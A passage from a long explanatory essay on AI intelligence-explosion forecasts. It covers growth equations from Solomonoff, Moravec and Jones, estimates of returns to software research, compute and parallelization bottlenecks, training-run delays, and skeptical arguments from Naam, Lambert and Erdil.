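One explanation, put forward in February 2026, is that reinforcement learning gave a temporary boost. It began as a tiny part of training, so companies could expand it much faster than their total compute. For example, if total training compute grows fivefold a year and reinforcement learning goes from 1% of it to 50% in two years, the compute for reinforcement learning grows 35-fold a year. After that, its share can at most double, so it can barely outgrow the total. The accompanying forecast was that growth in time horizons would start to slow in 2026 and return to doubling every seven months in 2027.

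METR's November estimate of 3.6 months shows no such return yet. The capability index was still rising at 14 points a year in early November. xAI said in July 2025 that it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the same scale as its initial training, so the easy expansion may have ended at one company before the prediction was made.

But the prediction hasn't clearly failed either. A slowdown in the last few months would barely show in a trend line fitted to two or three years of models, and METR's February and November horizons are hard to compare directly because METR changed its tasks. The reasoning about shares is sound, and if it is the main explanation, the slowdown should be obvious during 2027.

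Money would run short later than that. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months until the middle of 2029, when spending would reach 10% of US output, they would pass 12,000 hours, or six years of one person's work. Critics who argue that data centers will become too expensive therefore need to explain why AI that capable wouldn't change what people can afford or how they make chips.

### Whether AI could speed up its own hardware

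Proponents expect AI to help expand the supply of computing power. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill distinguish two feedback loops that involve hardware from one that involves only software. In the chip-design loop, AI designs better chips, which run more and better AI. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories and everything that supplies them.

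One trip around the chip-design loop has four stages:

1. Engineers design a chip. This takes two or three years, although overlapping teams let Nvidia bring out a new design about once a year.
2. A factory makes it. An advanced chip goes through many hundreds of processing steps over three months or more, followed by packaging and testing.
3. Data center operators install it, which takes between a few weeks and three months.
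4. The extra compute goes into AI that works on the next design.

AI could shorten the first stage to almost nothing, but the others would still take around half a year. The loop already exists on a small scale. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, found a way to simplify a circuit in an upcoming Google chip. It also made one heavily used calculation 23% faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

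Chip designs can still improve a lot. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2023 that the present type of chip could become about 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching physical limits. But a better design only helps in new chips. When the world's stock of AI chips triples in a year, two-thirds of it is new, so improvements spread quickly. If the stock grows by only half, a third of it is new. The chip-design loop therefore weakens when money for new chips runs short.

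The chip-production loop could in principle go much further, because it makes the supply of chips, power and factories grow together, but it is also much slower. John VerWey of Georgetown University found that chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 took almost two years to build on average, and engineers then need many more months to install the machines and get good chips out of them. A large data center takes two years to build. Buyers of big gas turbines now wait several years for delivery, and nuclear plants usually take much longer.

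If each cycle of this loop takes two years, it has to multiply output by more than six to keep chip supply growing at the present 2.5-fold a year. A tireless workforce could shorten the cycle by building around the clock and designing factories that are easier to build. It couldn't do much to speed up permits or the hardening of concrete, and someone would first have to manufacture the robots it needs.

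Factory output has grown very fast before. American military aircraft production rose from about 6,000 in 1940 to about 96,000 in 1944, doubling each year on average. The government paid whatever was needed, and much of the growth came from converting car plants and retraining their workers. Chipmaking has much less spare capacity to convert. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and it ships about fifty of them a year.

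## Equations for AI that improves AI

A feedback loop that runs through chip factories takes years to complete a cycle. Software changes much faster, because a company can start using a better AI system to develop its successor the same day, on the chips it already has. The main argument for an intelligence explosion is about this software loop. It starts from an equation relating the speed of AI progress to how good AI already is, not from a trend line, so the dispute is mostly about the equation's terms.

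### Solomonoff's and Moravec's models

Suppose that AI researchers running on ordinary computers can double the speed of computers in two years. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years in total, at which point computing speed is infinite.

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives this as a simple version of a much older model. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, used two equations:

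- dc/dt = Rx
- d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and AI, and x is the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is yearly spending on AI researchers. In the first equation, the same money adds more AI researchers as computing gets cheaper. In the second, a larger community makes the cost of computing fall faster. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, chose the constant a so that the human community alone would halve the cost of computing every four years.

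With any spending at all, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price could buy as many AI researchers as there are human ones, this takes less than five years. With a hundredth of that budget it takes a little over 21 years, which is less than five times as long. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

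The charge of exponentialism does apply to the second equation, which assumes that a community of constant size can cut costs by the same percentage forever. Solomonoff knew that past cuts had depended on a series of new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. For the technologies nobody had discovered yet, he wrote, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past". Keeping chips on schedule also took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

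The roboticist Hans Moravec tried weaker assumptions in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), which separates computer speed, V, from the world's stock of knowledge, W. If every new piece of knowledge multiplies speed, so that V = e^W, and people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers produce the knowledge instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, growth is hyperbolic, and speed reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec thought V = e^W was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. But speed still reached infinity when he tried V = W², and it grew exponentially only with V = W.

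Four years later Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed how thin the dividing line is. The equation

dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n), starting from x = 1,

reaches infinity at time n. An exponent of 2 gives infinity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at time 100. Only an exponent of exactly 1 gives ordinary exponential growth.

Moravec also found curves that rise faster than any exponential without ever becoming infinite. If dx/dt = x(1 + ln x), then x = e^(e^t − 1), which passes 100 million by time 3. As Ord points out, Ray Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with "the Singularity", preferred equations of this kind. Kurzweil thought a mathematical singularity was unlikely because he couldn't see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

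### Adding diminishing returns

Recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The other two letters stand for two kinds of diminishing returns:

- **λ (lambda)** measures how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate work or get in each other's way.
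- **β (beta)** measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a team of constant size can keep technology growing by the same percentage forever, as Solomonoff assumed. If it is 1, the same team's percentage growth rate halves every time technology doubles.

With a fixed number of human researchers and β above 0, growth keeps slowing. AI changes this because better software also means more researchers. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and let C be the computing power. The derivation has three steps:

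1. When AI does all the research, the amount of research labor is L = CA.
2. Putting this into Jones's equation gives dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).
3. Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δC^λ A^(λ−β).

If computing power stays fixed, the growth rate rises with A when λ is greater than β, and falls when λ is smaller. The ratio r = λ/β is the returns to software research, so growth accelerates when r is above 1. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the same condition. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 in exactly the same cases.)

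Researchers can estimate r from historical data. When research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, r is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of effort. For transistor counts, it was about five.

Ten doublings of A double the growth rate if λ − β is 0.1, because 2^(0.1 × 10) = 2, and halve it if λ − β is −0.1. The table shows how long progress takes if the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The last four columns are in months.

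| λ − β | Each doubling, compared with the last | 3 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% as long | 10.6 | 17.7 | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| 0.1 | 93% as long | 12.6 | 33.6 | 50.4 | 67.2 |
| 0 | The same | 13.5 | 45 | 90 | Never |
| −0.1 | 107% as long | 14.5 | 62.7 | 188 | Never |

The case of 0.39 comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* by Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), whose coauthors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. They averaged estimates from three areas of AI research and calculated that progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months. The same curve reaches infinity two months later. Chan and colleagues don't take the infinity literally, and say that computational and physical limits must eventually bring r below 1. AI 2027 applies its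 10% rule to time horizons, which gives the same kind of curve with 0.15 in place of 0.39.

Their example uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. This is hard to reconcile with researchers duplicating each other's work, and Jones's λ is at most 1. Solomonoff suggested something similar in an afterthought, arguing that the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than separate scientists can. But the speed of the explosion depends heavily on λ. With r unchanged, the tenfold speed-up takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 44 months if λ is 0.5.

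The threshold at r = 1 also applies only while computing power is fixed. If computing power keeps growing exponentially and r is below 1, the growth rate of A settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of computing power. With r at 0.8, this factor is 4, so if the compute used for AI research grew 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency would eventually grow 39-fold a year. An r of 0.8 would therefore mean that software can't keep accelerating by itself, but it could still improve very fast until the supply of chips stopped growing.

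Other feedback loops could make up for weak returns in software. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model research in several sectors, with the extra economic output funding more research. In a simple simulation, they automate all software research and only 5% of research elsewhere, and get a singularity within six years. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that a loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production, the slowest of the three.

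### More researchers or better ones

Ord notes that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in intelligence. A is efficiency, so raising it adds researchers of the same quality. Ord regards the result as something like a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself smarter.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks the simplification can also make an explosion look too easy. The equation treats researchers as interchangeable, so it implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

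In Tadepalli's model, AI research consists of many tasks, and doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. Efficiency is how much work AI gets out of each chip on the tasks it can do, and capability is the share of tasks it can do. If efficiency became unlimited while capability stayed the same, people would work only on the remaining tasks, which would limit research output. With Tadepalli's value for how well tasks substitute for each other, AI that can do half of the tasks raises research output at most about 6-fold. The limit is about 370-fold at 90% of tasks and about 130,000-fold at 99%.

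If capability improves but efficiency doesn't, AI can do more kinds of work, but a fixed number of chips has to cover all of them. Research output then can't exceed what the human researchers and the existing AI workforce could do together. For acceleration to last, capability and efficiency must each improve fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and fast progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other. However, an explosion in this model doesn't require AI to automate every task, as long as the share left to people keeps shrinking quickly.

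### Why the length of each step matters

All of these equations treat improvement as continuous, with each tiny gain in AI immediately speeding up the search for the next. In practice, a better system has to be designed, trained and put to work before it can help. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time. It could be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, months for one that trains a successor, and decades for one that replaces the machines used to print chips.

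If the generation time is fixed, nothing can become infinite in finite time, however large the gains are. Only a finite number of steps fit into any period, and each step adds a finite amount. The continuous equation dA/dt = A², starting from 1, reaches infinity at time 1. If A instead increases by A² once per unit of time, it goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 in five steps. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A is finite after every step.

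Ord proves a general rule, the Singularity Theorem. When improvement comes in steps, A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total, however many steps there are.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the number of steps increases.

Solomonoff's 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … meets the first condition. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink toward zero, but they don't meet it because their sum grows without limit. The size of each improvement hardly matters to the theorem. Improvements can even shrink steadily, provided that their sum grows without limit.

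The theorem is correct, but whether growth is singular is a poor guide to how dangerous it is, as two of Ord's examples show. In the first, the generation times are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and each step multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the nth step adds only 1/n to A. Only the second has a singularity, with A reaching infinity after about 100 units of time. If A starts at 1 in both, then after four steps, or about two units of time, it has 620 digits in the first example and is about 3 in the second.

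A more realistic version of Solomonoff's model limits how short a generation can be. Suppose each generation still doubles computing speed, but none can take less than three months. The doublings come after 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4 years. At year 4, speed is 32 times its starting level, rather than infinite as in the original model. From then on it doubles every three months, which is steady exponential growth of 16-fold a year. By year 6, speed has multiplied by about 8,000, compared with 8 if every doubling had taken two years.

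Three months is a plausible figure for AI today, since Chan and colleagues report that large training runs can take that long or longer. But Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that better algorithms could keep shortening training runs, as they have in the past. Developers can also improve a model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch. Ord accepts that generation times could fall greatly, but thinks they are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. The fastest loops, such as an AI rewriting its own tools, change only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, warns that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten the next.

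Progress is also constrained by work that researchers can't do at the same time. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects that Jones's equation allows arbitrarily fast progress given enough researchers. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, make them and test them in order.

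Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools and coordination can raise this ceiling, as when Anthropic developed teams of AI agents that divide up a project. If the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce grows, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly, the explosion is slower, or automation brings a period of faster growth that doesn't keep accelerating. Nobody has measured which case applies to AI research. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem and seeing when the extra agents start duplicating each other's work.

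### The phases of an explosion and the possible ceilings

Ord finds it quite plausible that generation times will reach a minimum while each generation keeps improving AI by a steady percentage. In that case, an intelligence explosion might have four phases:

1. AI improves exponentially at the speed of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall, so growth is superexponential.
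3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. AI approaches a ceiling, and its growth slows and levels off.

On this account, the critics are right that superexponential growth ends and that the whole curve is a kind of S-curve. But the first bend, between the second and third phases, comes when AI is improving faster than ever before, so someone who correctly predicted that bend could still badly misjudge how much AI would improve over the following year.

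The third phase depends on each generation adding the same percentage. If each generation added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once generation times stopped falling. If the percentage kept rising, growth would stay superexponential even with a fixed generation time.

Several different things could set the final ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments and couldn't predict chaotic systems far ahead.
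- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expanding to others would take a long time.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far less efficient than physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may make much poorer use of a computer than some other kind of program.
- **Training data.** Records contain little about some subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words.
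- **The starting system.** Flaws in the first self-improving AI could stop the process before it reaches any of the other limits.

The first two ceilings are probably too high to help a critic of explosion forecasts. The other four could be much lower.

If computing speed in Solomonoff's model with the three-month limit follows a logistic curve after year 4, with a ceiling at a million times the starting level, it reaches its inflection point late in the eighth year. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold delays the inflection point by only two and a half years. Ord also warns against assuming that every explosion would end at the same level, or that the resulting AI would be all-knowing.

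### What measurements can't settle

Ord argues that measuring r, or watching whether growth speeds up, can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. Whether A reaches infinity depends on returns at every level up to infinity, but researchers can measure returns only over the range that AI has already covered, and returns could rise or fall beyond it.

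Accelerating growth isn't proof of a singularity either. Suppose some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the monthly rate kept rising by 10 percentage points. The measure would never become infinite, though many people would see the first three months as the start of a hyperbola. It would still grow about 310-fold in the first year, which most people would call an explosion.

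Whether growth counts as accelerating can also depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating for players. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the odds that a program beats a given player have grown exponentially. But switching between a measure and its logarithm can't create or remove a singularity, because a quantity that grows without limit by a certain date does so on both scales.

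The curves are hard to tell apart in practice because they start out close together. In the table above, three doublings take 12.6 months if growth is slowly accelerating, 13.5 if it is exponential and 14.5 if it is slowing. Measurements of AI progress are too noisy to distinguish these reliably after a year. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds chance to the equation because the usual version can't be used to work out how early an observer could see acceleration.

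Measured returns above 1 are still some evidence for an explosion, and returns below 1 some evidence against. Ord suggests also tracking whether returns are rising or falling and how far generation times can shrink. Companies know their own generation times, and Ord proposes requiring them to report the figures.

### A tenfold speed-up without an explosion

AI progress could become dangerously fast even if the shape of the curve never changed. Ord imagines a world in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the speed-up then stays constant. Society would have to deal with a decade's worth of AI progress every year. If software efficiency had been doubling every 4.5 months, it would now double every two weeks, and a chart with a logarithmic scale would show a straight line ten times as steep as before.

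Jones's equation allows a jump like this even when r is below 1, because a sudden increase in the number of researchers speeds up progress immediately. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (range 2 million to 200 million) on its computing power, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs.

Suppose a company goes from 2,000 researchers to 20 million, a 10,000-fold increase. If λ is only 0.25, progress becomes ten times as fast. This assumes that the company has enough computing power left for experiments and that λ stays the same over an enormous range, which Trammell doubts. If β is 0.35, r is about 0.7 and progress slows from then on. Even so, software efficiency would grow a thousandfold in a little over six months, and progress would then still be five times as fast as before the jump.

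## Estimates of whether AI software research can sustain itself

Estimates of r, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, run from about 0.3 to 1.9 for AI. A fully automated research loop would speed up at the top of that range and fade at the bottom. Most estimates use the same few datasets, but they differ because researchers count effort differently and because some expect AI researchers to run short of chips for experiments.

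### What researchers have measured

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) fitted Jones's equation to several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteers test each proposed change on a shared network of computers. The researchers measured output by playing strength, counting every 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency. They measured input by the number of tests the network completed each day. From about 250 measurements of strength, they estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15.

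A common shortcut would have given a very different answer. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. The shortcut works only when technology grows at a steady rate, and it overestimates r if progress is slowing.

The data for AI itself were much thinner. Erdil and colleagues knew only that efficiency had doubled about every nine months in computer vision from 2012 to 2022 and about every 11 months in reinforcement learning from 2015 to 2019. They combined these averages with counts of the people publishing in each field and with loose starting assumptions about r. Most of their central estimates of r for AI and other software were above 1. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on these estimates when they argued in March 2025 that a software explosion was plausible.

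Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the same approach for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The example in which progress becomes ten times as fast in 17 months uses these values. According to Chan and colleagues, the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1.

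Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, started from the 2024 estimates, lowered them to allow for limited chips, and raised them because AI researchers would get smarter as well as more numerous. Their final range was 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

| Source | What counts as research effort | Central r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
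| Ho and Whitfill, three areas of AI | Papers published | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 across the three |
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | Not estimated |
| The same, with computing power fixed | OpenAI's staff only | 0.32 | Not estimated |
| Davidson and Houlden | Judgment, based on earlier estimates | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |

Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That estimate follows almost entirely from the range they chose. They treated all values between 0.4 and 3.6 as equally likely on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the probability above 1.

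The exact value of r for software matters less in the 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues, which also covers other kinds of research. In that model, software can fall somewhat short of the threshold on its own if progress in other fields or extra research money makes up the difference. Their simulation already includes some automation outside software, so it can't show that software alone would be enough.

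### Why research effort is hard to count

When both quantities grow steadily, r is the doubling time of research effort divided by the doubling time of efficiency. If computer vision became twice as efficient every nine months while the number of researchers doubled every 12 months, r is 1.33. If the number of researchers doubled every eight months, r is 0.89. Estimates of how fast the number of researchers grew depend on which papers are classified as computer vision, so that choice can move r across the threshold.

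There isn't a correct way to decide which research to count as contributing to language models. Ho and Whitfill point out that these models use "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network and were inspired by work on computer vision. Counting only papers about language leaves out the effort that went into residual connections, while counting all papers on computer vision includes many that never helped a language model.

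They also tried counting the people and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, its spending on compute about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of training language models about threefold. Compute took roughly two-thirds of the research budget, so they gave it two-thirds of the weight. In natural logarithms,

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96.

This method leaves out everyone who doesn't work at OpenAI. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth rate of effort and raise r. But outside ideas may be less useful to OpenAI because nobody has tested them on very large models.

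Output is just as hard to measure. The estimates mostly use training efficiency, meaning how little compute it takes to train a model of a given quality. But the number of AI researchers a company can run depends more directly on how little compute it takes to run a finished model. Chan and colleagues report that nobody knows whether returns are similar on the two measures. They also note that most estimates leave out gains made after the initial training, including those from better software tools for AI agents, and that counting these gains would raise r.

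A larger worry is that AI companies were buying many more chips while the efficiency gains took place. Some better methods only help when there is a lot of compute, as the transformer's history suggests. Statistics from those years would then overstate the researchers' contribution, because some of the gains depended on the chips. In that case, r would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

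The problem is worse for the economy as a whole. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the equation to American productivity from 1948 to 2014, they got an r of about 0.25. But research effort and productivity had both risen so smoothly that the 66 years of data were worth about three independent observations, and they couldn't statistically rule out that research had no effect on productivity. Using the economy's low r to argue against an AI explosion therefore requires assuming that research drives productivity, which the data don't establish.

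### Experiments need chips

Suppose an AI company has 2,000 researchers and 500 chips for each of them to run experiments on. It then replaces them with 20 million AI researchers. Even if the AI researchers needed no chips to run on, each would have only a twentieth of a chip for experiments. They could think much more carefully about what to test, but they couldn't run more tests than before, at least until they found ways to run each test with less computing power.

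This is the main objection to a loop that runs on software alone. How strong it is depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to labor, a company minimizing its costs will use σ% more compute per worker. Either input can largely replace the other when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, a shortage of either limits progress, however much there is of the other.

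The usual formula, with equal weight on labor L and compute K, is

research input = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

If ρ is negative, L^ρ goes to zero as the number of researchers grows without limit, so the research input can't exceed (½)^(1/ρ) times its starting level. For a ρ of −0.2, that limit is 2⁵, or 32. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, in which Davidson replies to the objection, gives about 30 for this case, even with unlimited godlike AI researchers. The table shows how quickly the limit changes with σ, and what the limit is if compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in the estimate for OpenAI.

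| σ | ρ | Limit with equal weights | Limit with two-thirds on compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | None | None |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024-fold | 58-fold |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32-fold | 7.6-fold |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4-fold | 2.3-fold |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2-fold | 1.5-fold |

A difference between 0.67 and 0.91 would be minor in most economic studies. Here it separates a modest speed-up from a gigantic one.

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ for AI research in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, compute and labor were strong substitutes, so a software loop could keep accelerating. Their alternative model accounted for frontier experiments getting bigger. A company with ten times the compute can't run any more full-scale experiments if each one also takes ten times the compute. In that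 model σ was about zero, so adding researchers without adding chips would achieve almost nothing.

Data from the same companies over the same years led to opposite answers, depending on how large a useful experiment was assumed to be. Whitfill and Wu also had only rough figures for research compute and wages.

Even when σ is exactly 1 and there is no fixed limit, scarce chips can stop the acceleration. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r falls to a third of its value if compute has two-thirds of the weight and doesn't grow. This lowers their central values from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and the OpenAI figure to 0.32.

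Those low values still allow rapid progress while the supply of chips is growing. With an r of 0.96 for labor and compute together, full automation, and a 2.5-fold yearly increase in computing power, software efficiency would eventually grow about 3.6-fold a year, slightly faster than the threefold growth used in the estimate. Progress would surge when AI researchers arrived, then slow to close to its earlier pace.

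### Ways around the shortage

Davidson argues that the number of full-scale experiments can't be the main driver of progress, because companies have been able to run fewer of them over time. Compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, while OpenAI's total compute has grown about fourfold. At those rates, the number of full-scale experiments OpenAI could run falls by a fifth each year. Software progress hasn't visibly slowed, though the number of researchers grew at the same time and may have made up for the decline in experiments.

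Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If the efficiency of AI doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips. Since both inputs grow, neither has to replace the other, and a loop could accelerate even with σ below 1. This argument fails if useful experiments must be run on frontier models. Greater efficiency lets the company train a more advanced model on its chips, and an experiment on that model takes up as large a share of them as before.

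Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can predict what will work in large models. Developers already use scaling laws for this, and AI researchers might find better ones. Chan and colleagues also suggest that AI could switch to research that needs less compute, or improve algorithms without experiments, as mathematicians do. They call the evidence on compute mixed. Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and seeing how much they discover, but tests at full scale would need cooperation from a company that can afford a frontier training run.

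The fixed limits in the table also depend on where the calculation starts. If it starts with a company that has today's chips and a single slow researcher, and gives compute and labor equal weight, then with a ρ of −0.2 no workforce of any size could achieve more than 32 times as much as that one person. Real AI companies employ thousands of people, and it would be strange if they were held to that limit. Labor and compute may not have equal weight today either, so the true limit could be well above or below 32.

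Chan and colleagues also argue for expecting a large speed-up because AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. That is probably true, but it is weak evidence that adding researchers would speed up progress much. With a ρ of −0.2 and equal weights, losing 90% of the researchers would cut the research input by 72%, while multiplying them tenfold would raise it only 2.8-fold.

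Data could run short as well. AI research has an advantage here because an AI agent can change a program, run it and quickly see whether the change helped, while in biology the agent may have to wait for cells to grow. Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely if most software progress turned out to come from better data instead of better algorithms.

### Waiting for training runs

A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers can't shorten it without more chips or better methods. In the example where progress becomes ten times as fast after 17 months, software efficiency grows about 11-fold in the last three of those months, so a model that finished a three-month training run at that point would have started with methods less than a tenth as efficient as the newest ones.

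Developers could use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making better models. To keep up with a tenfold speed-up, they would have to cut a training run from three months to nine days, which takes 3.3 doublings of efficiency. The example contains about 8.5 doublings, so nearly 40% of the gains would go into saving time. Davidson and Houlden's broad conclusions didn't change when they tested a version of their model in which some progress goes into faster training.

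Another way to save time is to keep improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much a model can be improved this way.

### Naam, Lambert and Erdil on a weak loop

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who foresaw the solar boom in 2011, wrote in September 2026 that, on the best current data, the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away.

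In a loop that only just sustains itself, each gain in AI leads to another of the same size. If the loop has a tenth to a fifth of that strength, each gain leads to a further gain a tenth to a fifth as large, which leads to a smaller one, and so on. With a fifth, the total is

1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + … = 1.25.

AI's help would then add 25% to the progress that people and new chips had made possible. With a tenth, it would add 11%.

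Naam argues that real research is much harder for AI than benchmark tasks, and that impressive-looking gains in AI lead to much smaller gains in the work it gets done. He also thinks progress gets harder over time, so companies may need better AI just to maintain the current pace. In that case, AI could be doing a great deal of research without visibly speeding up progress.

One reply is that the 2026 company data come from a loop that still includes many people. In a project whose steps must happen in sequence, automating half the work can at most double the speed, while automating 90% can make it up to ten times as fast. So a loop may look weak for years and then strengthen quickly as the last human steps disappear. Chan and colleagues, writing the same month, agree that productivity gains hadn't reached the level needed for an explosion, but think that gains from newer systems are probably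 approaching it.

Naam intends his claim to cover fully autonomous AI research too, so this reply doesn't refute it. But the published values of r don't support a shortfall as large as the one he claims. Even the lowest, 0.32, is about a third of the value required for a self-sustaining loop, though his measure of strength may not be directly comparable with r. Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The economist Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, is agnostic about the explosion and doubts that whether it happens matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be superhuman in most respects soon anyway.

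Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, accepts that AI will become central to building AI. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) says an explosion needs a loop that is closed, amplifies itself, and keeps running without losing efficiency. He expects friction to break all three conditions. As companies add more AI agents and compute to a problem, more of the work is wasted or repeated.

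Lambert's main example is that AI agents do well when they have one number to improve, such as a model's error on a test. A model with a lower error isn't necessarily more useful to people. The best human researchers get many ideas to work together while balancing many goals, which he considers a very different skill. He writes that in the later stages of training, over 90% of the difficulty lies in the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other tasks.

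Lambert's third condition is stricter than necessary. Jones's equation already accounts for duplicated work (λ) and the growing difficulty of finding ideas (β). If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%, and each doubling of efficiency makes the next one harder. The loop still accelerates, because r is 1.25. The losses Lambert describes would have to bring r below 1 to prevent this, and he doesn't estimate their size.

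A better objection is that automated research is narrow, so AI may not be able to do all of the work. Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. Whether it does will depend on the measure, since an index of AI capability can rise in a straight line while the underlying efficiency grows exponentially.

Ege Erdil coauthored the 2024 estimates that proponents of an explosion rely on, but he is fairly skeptical of one. In 2025 he and Matthew Barnett doubted that a software explosion would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden think one would probably last through at least several tenfold improvements.

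### Arguments from the history of science

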